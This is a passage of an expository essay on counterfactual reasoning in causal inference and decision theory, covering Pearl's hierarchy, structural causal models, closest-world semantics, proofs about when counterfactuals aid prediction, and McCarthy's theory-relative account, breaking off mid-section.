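# How counterfactual knowledge supports prediction and planning by agents

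## What a counterfactual is and how it differs from a prediction

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would happen, or would have happened, if something false or not yet settled were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the examples "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" and "if cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot." Philosophers use such sentences to analyse causation, knowledge and free will. A civil court uses one when it asks whether the plaintiff would have escaped injury but for the defendant's act. An agent that plans, whether a person or a program, needs something like counterfactuals to compare courses of action when it can take only one.

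The "if" clause of a counterfactual can turn out to be true, so the name is slightly misleading. A doctor may say that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now, and mean it as evidence that Jones did swallow arsenic. Grammar is a better guide to which sentences are counterfactuals, as a standard pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination shows. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. The first sentence is about what to believe if we learn that Oswald wasn't the killer, while the second, the counterfactual, is about how events would have gone if he hadn't been.

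### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, which he links to seeing, doing and imagining. His note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* illustrates them with a shop. Sales records show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The shop can't use those records alone to predict what will happen if it doubles its prices, because customers will react to the change. Even with both records and price experiments, it generally can't determine what a particular customer would have done last week at a different price.

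*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the differences numerically with an invented drug. In its example, a quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all other patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors cannot see resistance, but they can see high blood pressure, which only resistant people have. Nine times in ten, they prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the others.

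P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y given the observation that X has the value x, such as the probability that a patient survives given that she took the drug. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. These figures are the right ones for someone who only wants to forecast survival from medical files.

If a health official gives the drug to everyone, survival falls to 25%. If the official withholds it from everyone, survival is 40%. This is an intervention, written P(y | do(x)), because the official sets X from outside. The drug is harmful on average. It looked helpful in the files because patients who were prescribed it were more likely to be resistant, but prescribing it does not make anyone resistant.

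For a patient who went without the drug and died, the counterfactual question is whether he would have survived had he taken it. The probability that he would have is written P(y_x | x′, y′), meaning the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. It is about 2%. The official's 25% also concerns taking the drug, but the 2% takes into account this patient's history, which is evidence about whether he was resistant. Doctors seldom leave a resistant patient untreated, and most untreated resistant patients live, so very few of the untreated patients who died were resistant. For a patient who went without the drug and lived, the chance that he would also have lived with it is about 11%.

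No trial can measure that last kind of quantity directly, because nobody can bring the dead patients back and treat them. But a model that answers questions about what would have happened can also answer questions about interventions and observations, as Pearl points out in his note.

### Looking forward and looking back

Authors use the word "counterfactual" for two things. An action conditional states what would happen if an agent took a given action, considered before it acts. A hindsight counterfactual states what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different, given what was observed. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example of each. Asking how the probability of heart failure changes if we persuade a patient to exercise calls for an action conditional, while asking whether a particular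 patient would have had heart failure if he had started exercising a year earlier calls for a hindsight counterfactual.

Decision theorists tend to use the word "counterfactual" for predictions as well. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes an agent's whole comparison of its options as counterfactual reasoning, and maintains that such reasoning before a decision is not truly different from such reasoning afterward. The statistician Philip Dawid complains in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) that "often the word counterfactual is misused to mean hypothetical". He regards working out the effects of causes as forecasting under a hypothesis, and thinks that only the search for the causes of effects needs true counterfactuals. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, describing interventional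 questions as typically prospective and counterfactual ones as typically retrospective.

Dawid seems right that the two deserve separate names, though the boundary is less sharp than his wording suggests. They differ in how much the speaker already knows about the case. Schölkopf and colleagues put both on one scale by writing P(A | B, do(C)), where B is the evidence in hand. This is a plain intervention when B is empty and a full counterfactual when B contains every hidden condition of the case. Most real decisions fall somewhere between. In the invented population, a doctor who has measured high blood pressure knows, before anyone has taken the drug, that her patient is resistant and that the drug will save him. The same scale explains why researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward, sometimes say that a Q function supplies counterfactuals. A Q function estimates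 the return from an action in a given state. It is closer to an intervention, which is why a program can estimate it from data.

### Structural causal models and the three steps

Pearl's tool for all these questions is the structural causal model: a set of functions, one per variable, that compute each variable from its causes and from background factors. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues give, a model consists of

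- background factors U, whose values come from outside the model;
- observed variables V;
- for each observed variable a function vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and uᵢ for its background factors;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the background factors.

The only randomness in the model is in P(U), the probability distribution over the background factors. Once those factors are fixed, the functions determine every other variable, provided that no variable is an indirect cause of itself. Background factors often represent what is particular to an individual, such as resistance in the drug example.

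For example, suppose two dice show U₁ and U₂, and a clerk records their sum, X = U₁ + U₂, and their difference, Y = U₁ − U₂. Anyone who sees a sum of 2 knows that both dice show 1 and that the difference is zero. Now suppose instead that the clerk writes down 2 for the sum whatever the dice show. The model represents this intervention, do(X = 2), by replacing the function for X with the constant 2. The function for Y doesn't change, so the probability that the difference is zero remains 1/6.

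A hindsight counterfactual takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background factors of the case from the evidence, or at least update their probabilities.
2. Change the mechanism: replace the function for the variable in the "if" clause with the value that the clause calls for, and leave the other functions alone.
3. Predict, by running the changed model forward from the background factors of step 1.

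Predicting the result of an action without evidence about the particular case requires only changing the mechanism and working out what follows. A counterfactual also requires using such evidence to update the background factors. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) identifies this update as what distinguishes counterfactuals and why they require more knowledge, since inferring hidden conditions from visible results requires knowing how those conditions produce the results.

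Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, which dates from 1995, work through the steps using the example of a firing squad. A captain waits for a court's decision and then signals either to shoot a prisoner or to release him. Bob is one of several riflemen, and he fires if and only if the captain signals to shoot. The prisoner dies if Bob fires or if the captain signals to shoot, since the other riflemen will obey. With C for the captain's signal, B for Bob's shot and T for the prisoner's death, the model is B = C and T = (B or C). The court's decision is a background factor that determines C.

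Bob has fired and the prisoner is dead. Would the prisoner have lived if Bob had held his fire? We first infer from Bob's shot that the captain signalled, so C = 1. We then replace B = C with B = 0. Finally, we run the model, which gives T = (0 or 1) = 1, so the prisoner would still have died. Someone outside the yard who knows the rules and hears only that Bob did not fire should instead infer that the captain gave no signal and that the prisoner is alive. She reasons from Bob's inaction back to its usual cause. Replacing B = C with B = 0 blocks that inference by cutting the link between Bob and the captain.

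This case is simple because nobody errs, but Balke and Pearl also allow for mishaps. Suppose the captain signalled release and the prisoner died anyway. Two explanations need only one mishap each. Either Bob's finger slipped on the trigger, or the prisoner died of fright. Had Bob not fired, the prisoner would have lived in the first case but still died in the second, so the answer depends on how likely each mishap is. If slips are three times as likely as deaths from fright, and we ignore rarer combinations, the chance that the prisoner would have lived is three in four. Here abduction yields a range of possible backgrounds, and the prediction runs forward from each of them.

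This procedure makes the strong assumption that the background factors are the same in the imagined case as in the actual one. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), Dawid and Monica Musio discuss a woman who took the drug Lipitor and has diabetes. To determine whether she would have diabetes if she had not taken it, the structural approach uses a background variable that, together with whether she took Lipitor, completely determines the outcome. They remark that such a collection of factors "may not be easy to comprehend, let alone specify". Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the three steps *define* what a counterfactual is in such a model. The procedure gives the right answer about the world only to the extent that the model represents the mechanisms correctly.

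### Closest worlds

Before structural models became common, philosophers had an account of counterfactuals, and its best-known versions come from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On their view, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. This explains why a match would light if struck, even though it would not light in a room without oxygen, because worlds where the room has no oxygen are further from ours. Lewis first took "closest" to mean most similar overall. Kit Fine objected that if Nixon had pressed a button that launches nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war, yet a world where a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied by ranking kinds of similarity. Avoiding widespread violations of natural law matters most, then matching our history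 exactly over as large a region as possible, then avoiding small violations. This handles Fine's example, but not the case of a gambler who declines to bet on heads and then sees the coin land heads. Most people say he would have won if he had bet, which assumes the coin would still have landed heads, but the ranking gives little reason to assume that. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, objected to comparing whole worlds and wanted to base counterfactuals on approximate theories instead.

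A structural model handles the gambler easily because his bet is not among the causes of the toss, so the toss stays as it was. Otherwise the two approaches are similar. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes Lewis's imagined change as a "small miracle" that cuts an event off from its causes, and replacing a function with a constant has the same effect. The paper also formalises a rival reading that keeps every law intact and lets the background conditions differ. On that reading, if Bob had not fired, it would have been because the captain had not signalled, and the prisoner would be alive. People sometimes speak like this, for instance when they ask how the past must have differed for the present to be different. The reading is awkward for choosing actions because it treats Bob's not firing as if it could affect whether the captain signalled.

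### Two models that agree on every experiment

Two small models show how much hindsight can differ from prediction. Let U be a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. An agent sets X to 0 or 1, and Y is the result. In model A, Y = U, so X has no effect. In model B, Y = X xor U, where "xor" (exclusive or) gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match.

| | Model A: Y = U | Model B: Y = X xor U |
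|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y = 1 if the agent sets X = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that Y = 1 if the agent sets X = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of U, after seeing X = 1 and Y = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of Y in that case, had X been 0 | 1 | 0 |

In model B, the value of X determines whether Y copies the coin or reverses it. A reversed fair coin is still fair, so an experimenter who sets X a million times and records Y will find the same frequencies whichever model is true. But if a trial gives X = 1 and Y = 1, the coin came up 1 under model A and 0 under model B. Had X been 0 in that trial, Y would still have been 1 under model A but would have been 0 under model B.

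*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same example, borrowed from Pearl, in the form of a bet on a coin toss. The player wins one game by guessing the toss correctly, and wins the other whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. No strategy beats even odds in either game, but only a player who loses the guessing game can truthfully say "I would have won if I had guessed differently".

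Such gaps also arise without a perfectly fair coin. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that gaps between the layers are the rule, and *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) uses this pair of models as the building block for much larger families. What these gaps imply is in dispute. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), Dawid holds that data cannot corroborate claims about the causes of effects and that there is therefore no point in developing a theory of them. That conclusion seems hasty, because although records of X and Y cannot separate the two models, inspecting the coin or reading the rules of the game would. The example shows only that anyone who asserts a hindsight counterfactual relies on knowledge of the mechanism beyond the results of experiments on X and Y.

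### Utility, policies and planning

None of these conditionals recommends anything until somebody cares about the outcome. A utility function represents an agent's goals as a numerical ranking of outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes that serve the goals better. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o), summed over the outcomes o.

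If survival has utility 1 and death 0 in the invented drug example, giving everyone the drug has an expected utility of 0.25 per patient and giving it to nobody has 0.40, so an official limited to those two options should withhold it. The advice would be reversed if the official used the observational figures in the formula instead, which are 0.74 with the drug and 0.32 without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard view in decision theory and economics is that an action is rational if and only if it maximises expected utility, but the right definition of expected utility remains controversial. The formula above follows causal decision theory, which evaluates each action by what would happen if the agent took it.

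A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Give the drug to patients with high blood pressure and to no one else" is a policy. Using the drug model's equations, we can calculate that survival under this policy is about 47%, which is higher than if everyone or no one received the drug.

An agent plans by using a world model to work out the consequences of possible actions or policies before choosing among them. A world model is the agent's internal means of predicting what follows from a state and an action. Planning is based on action conditionals, which state what would happen if the agent took a given action. When a plan fails, the agent also needs hindsight. Balke and Pearl describe a planner that finds the world in an unexpected state and has to establish whether an earlier decision or some outside event caused this. To do so, the planner has to return to the decision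 and ask what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

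## Proofs about prediction: when counterfactuals add information

*The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* (Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) proves that an ideal reasoner, who has already drawn every consequence of her evidence, forecasts no better after adding her conclusions about what would have happened. A planner that reasons this well therefore can't improve its next forecast by asking what would have happened if it had chosen differently. The proof takes only a few lines, and its assumptions are the most interesting part.

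### How hypotheses support a counterfactual

In each period of the model, a reasoner sees some circumstances, which may include her own action, and then an outcome. A state is a record of the circumstances and outcomes in every period. A history h is the part of that record she has seen so far, including the current circumstances but not the current outcome. The set [h] consists of all states that begin with h.

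She forecasts with the help of hypotheses. A hypothesis A is any set of states, namely those in which it is true, so a general law, a rule of thumb or an analogy with one past case can all serve. A function φ gives each hypothesis a weight of zero or more. History h refutes A if no state in A begins with h. To judge how likely it is that the next outcome will fall in some set Y′, she adds up the weights of the unrefuted hypotheses that guarantee it:

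total for Y′ = Σ φ(A), summed over every A for which A ∩ [h] is not empty and all states in A ∩ [h] have their next outcome in Y′.

Suppose now that h is the actual history and she wonders about another history, h′, which can no longer happen. She has learned from h that some of the hypotheses compatible with h′ are false, so she should use only those compatible with both histories and add up the weights of the ones that guarantee a given outcome at h′. No state begins with both h and h′, but a general rule can be compatible with both because it covers many states, some beginning with h and others with h′.

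A woman who has kept her hand out of the fire can be sure that the fire would have burned it, because the rule that fire burns things has survived countless tests and every analogy with a past burn supports the same conclusion. Nobody can say much about what would have happened without gravity, because rules about worlds without gravity have survived only because they haven't been tested. The 2008 bankruptcy of the bank Lehman Brothers lies between these extremes. The record might fit a rule that confidence returns when a government rescues all the large institutions, and it might also fit a rule that a crisis follows when a government rescues a few. These rules imply different answers about whether a rescue would have averted the crisis, so a person's belief about it depends on how much weight she gives to each.

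Counterfactual beliefs of this kind can change after the event. Suppose John studies for an exam instead of going to a party, and we have no firm view about whether he would have passed if he had gone. Learning that he failed rules out some of our hypotheses, so we become more confident that he would also have failed if he had gone to the party.

The same method yields action conditionals. In a game where the players move in turn, a player who intends to make the recommended move still needs a belief about what the others would do if she made a different one. Suppose all the weight is on hypotheses of the form "everyone plays the last k stages by backward induction" (working out the best final move first and reasoning back from there). A deviation k stages before the end refutes the hypotheses about the last k stages or more, but not those about shorter endings. She can still use these to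 predict how the others would respond, and so find that deviating would not benefit her.

### Why a perfect reasoner gains nothing

Suppose the reasoner treats a counterfactual conclusion as if it were data. She is certain that, had h′ occurred, the outcome would have been in a set Y₀. In this model, certainty means that every hypothesis with positive weight that is compatible with both histories allows only outcomes in Y₀ at h′. She adds the conclusion to her evidence and discards every hypothesis that conflicts with it, meaning every A containing a state that begins with h′ and then has an outcome outside Y₀. By Proposition 1, her forecasts do not change.

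To prove it, take any set of outcomes Y′ and compare its total weight before and after. She only discards hypotheses, so the total cannot rise. Suppose she discards a hypothesis A that had counted towards Y′. A must be compatible with h to have counted, and she discarded it because it contains a state that begins with h′ and has an outcome outside Y₀. A is therefore compatible with both histories, and since she was certain of Y₀, its weight must be zero, so discarding it leaves the total unchanged.

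Di Tillio and colleagues compare this with Gerhard Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem in logic. Roughly, anything a logician can prove with a lemma, she can also prove directly from the premises that established the lemma. The counterfactual plays the role of the lemma here. It may be convenient to state, but everything that follows from it already followed from the hypotheses and the evidence.

A small example shows where the assumption of certainty matters. Suppose an agent took action a today and got a result of 1. It will take action b tomorrow and wants to forecast the result. It considers adding to its data the claim that b would also have given 1 today.

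| Surviving hypotheses about b, with weights | Forecast that b gives 1 tomorrow | Forecast after adding the "fact" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 every day (0.7); 1 today but 0 from tomorrow (0.3) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 every day (0.7); 0 every day (0.3) | 0.7 | 1 |

In the top row, both hypotheses imply that b would have given 1 today, so adding this counterfactual eliminates neither of them and leaves the agent just as unsure about tomorrow. In the bottom row, the rival hypothesis implies that b would have given 0, so adding that b would have given 1 eliminates the rival and makes the agent certain about tomorrow. This certainty is unjustified, because the agent has only rounded a probability of 0.7 up to 1.

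The rounding is a mistake by the agent's own weights. If those weights are good probabilities, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 1 has one of 0.30. An agent that kept track of its uncertainty would consider both possible "facts" and average over them. If b would have given 1 today, it will certainly give 1 tomorrow, and if b would have given 0, it certainly won't. The average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is the agent's original forecast. Di Tillio and colleagues expect their result to carry over to probabilistic counterfactuals in this way, under reasonable assumptions.

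### A Bayesian with no counterfactual beliefs

A Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to states and discards the states that her evidence rules out. Di Tillio and colleagues take this to mean that she gives weight only to hypotheses that consist of a single state, or complete record. If she has some confidence in a general rule, she must divide that confidence among the records in which the rule holds. Their Observation 1 is that such a reasoner has no counterfactual beliefs. A record can begin with h or h′ but not both, so when h occurs, she discards every hypothesis that could have informed her about h′.

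A reasoner of this kind spreads the 0.7 weight of the rule "b gives 1 every day" over many records. In some she takes a today, and in others she takes b. Once she takes a, only the records with a remain, and none of them contains a result for b today. She no longer has the rule that connected the two groups of records.

Whether counterfactuals add information depends heavily on what counts as a state. *Counterfactual Spaces* assigns ordinary probabilities to pairs of factual and counterfactual outcomes. Suppose the pair (result of a, result of b) is (1, 1) with probability 0.7 and (1, 0) with probability 0.3. If a gives 1, a Bayesian can conclude by ordinary conditioning that b would have given 1 with probability 0.7. Structural causal models do the same with background factors, and decision theorists routinely start from states that fix the consequence of every available act.

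Di Tillio and colleagues do mention that some Bayesians get counterfactuals from additional constructions. So the observation is correct for Bayesians whose states record only what actually happens, but many Bayesians use richer states. Richer states require beliefs about how actual and counterfactual outcomes are related, and because nobody ever sees both, those beliefs have to come from something other than the recorded data.

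### Why people use counterfactuals anyway

People often argue about what would have happened, and Di Tillio and colleagues suggest three reasons why. One is that counterfactuals are left over from past decisions. Someone choosing between a and b has to predict the result of each. After she chooses a, she still remembers her prediction about b, though she no longer needs it.

John's exam is a problem for this explanation. After he failed, we revised our opinion about the party using evidence that did not exist when he made his choice, and a mere leftover would not have changed. Perhaps the revision is only a by-product, because we now think the exam was hard and the counterfactual changes with that belief. But people also use revised counterfactuals. The paper imagines someone who concludes, after twenty years' experience, that she would have been better off in another career, and who offers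 this as advice about a present choice. Many counterfactuals may begin as leftovers, but that doesn't explain why people keep updating them.

Counterfactuals may also add assumptions to the reasoner's original model. Statisticians do something similar when they fill in missing data with estimates from comparable cases before analysing them. The estimates rest on assumptions about how the data arose, and when data are scarce, a forecaster who makes such assumptions may do better than a more cautious one. Added assumptions explain how a counterfactual can change a forecast in the bottom row of the table. But the change comes entirely from the assumption, so the forecast gets better or worse depending on whether the assumption is true. According to the paper, people can also choose counterfactuals to fit political opinions they already hold.

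The most convincing explanation is that nobody reasons perfectly. Proposition 1 assumes logical omniscience, which here means that the reasoner has already considered and weighed every hypothesis, so nothing can surprise her. With only ten periods, two possible circumstances and two possible outcomes, there are 4¹⁰ states, or about a million, and 2 to the power of 4¹⁰ hypotheses. A real person has considered a tiny fraction of them. She may not know what she thinks of a rule until she works out what it implies for a case that never occurred. Someone who believes that rescues always restore confidence might imagine a rescue of Lehman Brothers, find it implausible that confidence would have returned, and give the rule less weight. The statistician Leonard Savage likewise thought that the critical part of learning was the effort of forming initial beliefs, and that updating them was comparatively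 routine.

The proposition allows for this benefit but doesn't prove that it exists. A person who imagines alternatives may notice a pattern she had missed, or she may convince herself of one that doesn't exist. No theorem about perfect reasoners can show which is more common, because that depends on how people reason.

### When background factors persist

Patrik Hoyer (2006) raises a more sweeping objection in *The meaning of counterfactuals*, a letter to Judea Pearl on Pearl's blog. He argues that a decision maker needs only an ordinary prediction about an intervention, P(future | do(action), see(context)), which is the probability of future outcomes given her action and what she has observed. He imagines betting on behalf of his team that two dice will not both show six. They do, and the team loses a dollar. The team would have won if he had bet the other way, yet any reasonable teammate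 would thank him for betting as he did.

Pearl wrote in his book that almost every decision requires counterfactual expectations, and gave an example from economics. Given that the price of a product today is p₀, what demand would we expect today if we had set the price at p₁ instead? Hoyer proposes adding variables for tomorrow's price and demand, with the same mechanisms and background factors as today's. We can then ask what demand to expect tomorrow if we set tomorrow's price to p₁, having seen today's price. This question has the same numerical answer as Pearl's but doesn't involve a counterfactual.

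Pearl replied that November and largely agreed about models that keep track of time. He defended counterfactuals for models without dates. In those models, P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of y if we set X to x and *later* observe z. When z is an effect of X and we observe z before acting, we need a different quantity, the probability of y if we set X to x after observing z. Pearl writes this as P(y_x | z).

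Model B from the previous section, in which Y = X xor U and U is a fair coin, shows how much these can differ. After we observe X = 1 and Y = 1, the probability that Y would have been 1 had X been 0 is zero. But P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0), Y = 1) is 1, because it conditions on Y being 1 after we set X to 0.

Hoyer's translation works because tomorrow's variables share today's background factors. Hindsight improves a forecast if the real background factors last until tomorrow, but not otherwise. Model B also shows this, for an agent that has seen X = 1 and Y = 1 today and will set X again tomorrow.

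| What happens to the coin U overnight | Chance that Y = 1 tomorrow if X = 0 | Chance that Y = 1 tomorrow if X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays as it is | 0 | 1 |
| Someone tosses it again | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| It stays with probability 0.8; otherwise someone tosses it again | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the coin stays as it is, "Y would have been 0 if X had been 0" is also a correct forecast of what setting X to 0 will do tomorrow. An agent that wants Y = 1 can guarantee it by repeating X = 1, whereas without today's result it could do no better than even odds. If someone tosses the coin again, the counterfactual about today is still true but doesn't help predict tomorrow's result. In general, if the coin stays with probability r and otherwise gets a fresh toss, repeating X = 1 gives Y = 1 with probability (1 + r)/2, so knowing today's result helps steadily less as r falls.

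Hoyer's dice are like the fresh toss. The bettor now knows that the other bet would have won, but the chance of two sixes on the next throw is still 1 in 36. Pearl's reply mentions a drug to which a few patients are allergic, and an allergy is much more like a coin that isn't tossed again. If a patient survives a bad reaction, learning that she would have been fine without the drug is an excellent reason not to prescribe it again.

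The persistent factor is easiest to find when it adds to the effect of the action. Suppose demand is 100 − 2 × price + U, where U is this factor, and the shop sells 90 units at a price of 10. The formula without U gives 80, so U = 10. If U is still 10 tomorrow, the shop should expect to sell 70 units at a price of 20, rather than the 60 predicted without U. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) describes reusing the observed residual (here, U) under a different action, and notes that this can fail where disturbances multiply the effect of an action or where objects come into contact.

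None of this contradicts Proposition 1. The forecaster in model B does better because she saw today's result and knows that the coin persists. If her model covers both days, she can go straight from today's result to tomorrow's forecast without saying what would have happened today. Her advantage is over someone who ignores today's result and relies on average effects.

An agent can even forecast correctly and still be wrong about what would have happened. Suppose that Y shows the coin, as in model A, but that overnight someone turns the coin over if the agent is going to change X, and leaves it alone otherwise. Then Y changes from one day to the next exactly when X does. The same is true of model B with a persistent coin, so no two-day experiment on X and Y can distinguish the two models. After X = 1 and Y = 1, both predict that setting X = 0 tomorrow will give Y = 0. But if X had been 0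 *today*, Y would have been 0 according to model B, and 1 according to the model with the overnight turning. The same problem can arise with robots. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) points out that two models may match on every visible trajectory and still differ on which hidden friction or contact lay behind a particular run.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that such ambiguity is almost universal. The theorem concerns all structural causal models over a fixed set of observed variables, each with finitely many values, in which no variable causes itself, even indirectly. Each model determines all the facts at each of Pearl's three layers. The facts at the counterfactual layer are the joint probabilities of what would happen in the same case under several different interventions, where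 not intervening counts as one of the options.

A higher layer *collapses* to a lower one in model M if every model that agrees with M on the whole lower layer also agrees with M on the whole higher layer, so that complete knowledge of the lower layer would determine the higher one. The theorem states that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, once we group together models that agree on all three layers. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would therefore have zero probability of containing a collapse.

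Without added assumptions, observations never determine all the facts about interventions. Interventions determine all the counterfactuals only in exceptional models. The theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the lower layer, so larger samples do not help.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives an example, restated here as a drug trial, in which interventional results do not determine a counterfactual probability. Half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. These rates fit a population in which half of all patients always recover and the other half never do. They also fit one in which a share ε of all patients recover only with the drug, another ε recover only without it, and the groups that always and never recover each shrink to 1/2 − ε. The recovery rate with the drug is still (1/2 − ε) + ε = 1/2, and so is the rate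 without it. A randomised trial therefore gives the same results for every ε from 0 to 1/2. But the chance that a patient who took the drug and recovered would have failed to recover without it is 2ε, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Model A is the case ε = 0 and model B is the case ε = 1/2.

If we assume that the drug never prevents a recovery, then no patients recover only without it, so ε = 0. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) discusses a similar assumption, that physical activity never causes diabetes. Researchers may have good reasons for such an assumption, but no trial can measure the probability they are setting to zero.

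The theorem still allows experiments to determine many particular counterfactuals. If every patient in an ideal trial recovers with the drug, then a patient who went without it and died would have recovered with it. If the result of *every* intervention is certain, all the counterfactuals follow, which is the simplest case of collapse. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) claims another exception for language models. In its causal models, observational and counterfactual probabilities take the same form when we condition only on the root variable, which has no causes inside the model, although the two probabilities still mean different things.

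Ibeling and Icard prove that we cannot find out by experiment that we are in one of the exceptional cases. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests whose probability of accepting it never exceeds some fixed error rate if it is false, and approaches 1 if it is true. No hypothesis that would license arbitrary counterfactual inferences from observations and experiments is verifiable, even for someone who can run every conceivable experiment. For example, we cannot verify that a machine is deterministic. Even if it has given the same result a million times, it may have a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a different one, and however long we watch, some smaller chance remains possible. Knowing the variables' order in time does not help.

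The amount of missing information can also be large. Emadi considers m separate pairs of variables, each of which may follow a rule like model A's or one like model B's. All 2ᵐ combinations give the same results in every experiment that fixes variables at chosen values, so someone who knows all those results still needs about m more bits, one per pair, to answer the counterfactual questions. In a more elaborate construction, the number of missing bits grows with the square of the number of variables. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and a scientist who knows something about the mechanisms may need far fewer bits. Bareinboim and colleagues mention Newtonian physics and molecular biology as fields where researchers can sometimes establish the mechanisms and then compute any counterfactual from them.

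## Conceptual analysis: how goals make a counterfactual useful

Someone who knows the mechanisms behind an event can compute far more counterfactuals about it than she could use. A motorist could work out how yesterday's drive would have gone if every other car had been yellow, but the answer wouldn't change how she drives today. Philosophers have mostly studied whether counterfactuals are true, which is a separate question from whether they are worth knowing. Fernandes writes in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that the standard way to defend a method of evaluating counterfactuals is to argue that its results match our intuitive judgements or ordinary English usage. Such an argument doesn't explain why we care about the results.

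In a draft note, *The AI Uses of Counterfactuals* (1985), McCarthy argued that researchers in artificial intelligence should first ask how counterfactuals help solve problems. He borrowed two examples from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atomic bomb, or he would have used catapults. McCarthy could imagine the bomb sentence coming up in an argument about whether scruples hold back modern armies, but he thought the catapult sentence was only a joke. He thought any theory that treats the two as equals must be mistaken.

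### Truth relative to a theory

McCarthy needed an account of how counterfactuals can be true before asking which ones are useful. In *A Cartesian Product Theory of Counterfactuals* (1983), he imagines two ski instructors who watch a student fall. One says that the student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. The other says that bending his knees wouldn't have helped, but that putting his weight on his downhill ski would have. They then watch a videotape of the fall and agree that bending his knees would have prevented it. (In a later draft, *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories* (1986), the tape supports the claim about the downhill ski instead.) The example raises the question of how they can agree about something that never happened.

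McCarthy answers that the instructors share a theory of skiing. It treats the skier as a jointed stick figure whose limbs have mass. The shape of the hill and how he moves his joints determine whether he falls. The tape shows the instructors the hill and the movements, so they can change one movement, keep the rest, and work out the result. A computer program with the same theory and the same tape could do the same.

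The theory is approximate in two ways. It covers only skiing, and it takes the skier's movements as inputs without predicting them, so the instructors don't have to explain how he would have come to bend his knees. Someone looking for the closest possible world in which he bent them would need that explanation, and McCarthy makes fun of this approach with an example. Perhaps the student's knees are stiff from a childhood car accident, which happened because a mosquito annoyed his father at the wheel. But without the accident he would have worried less, eaten more, and fallen anyway because he was too fat.

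A planner's model of itself needs the same limitation. McCarthy's 1999 glossary *A Lot of Concepts* describes a robot that compares its choices by treating its own outputs as free variables, ignoring how it is deciding. If it tried to predict its own choice first, it would have no alternatives left to compare.

McCarthy argues that even if truth is relative to a theory, we can't make a counterfactual true just by picking a convenient theory, because experience favours some theories over others. Generations of instructors have tested the theory of skiing on many falls, and its success gives us reason to treat its counterfactuals as claims about the world. He also suggests a weaker requirement, that the counterfactual be true in every good theory of skiing. Where no theory applies, as with "if wishes were horses, beggars would ride", he accepts that the sentence has no definite truth value.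 Sentences about what would have followed if the South had won the American Civil War are meaningful to the extent that we have a theory of history to base them on.

A theory can also be too detailed. In one of Lewis's examples, a party would have gone well if Otto had come, but not if Anna had come too. McCarthy (1980) points out that people judge this using a theory of parties whose elements are people's personalities. Trying to judge it in terms of atoms and molecules would only produce confusion.

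This account explains why the instructors can settle their disagreement while historians arguing about Lehman Brothers may be unable to settle theirs. It does not help us choose between two good theories that disagree. McCarthy seems content with that, since he wanted counterfactuals that a program could compute and was willing to leave many others unresolved.

### Changing one coordinate

The skier's movements are separate inputs, so the instructors can change one and leave the others fixed. McCarthy calls a structure of this kind a Cartesian product, the mathematical term for the set of all combinations of values of several components. Suppose a state has components x₁, …, xₙ with current values x₁⁰, …, xₙ⁰, and f is some quantity that depends on them. Then "if xᵢ were b, f would be c" means

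f(x₁⁰, …, b, …, xₙ⁰) = c,

where b replaces the current value of xᵢ and nothing else changes. McCarthy and his later co-author Tom Costello call these *Cartesian counterfactuals*.

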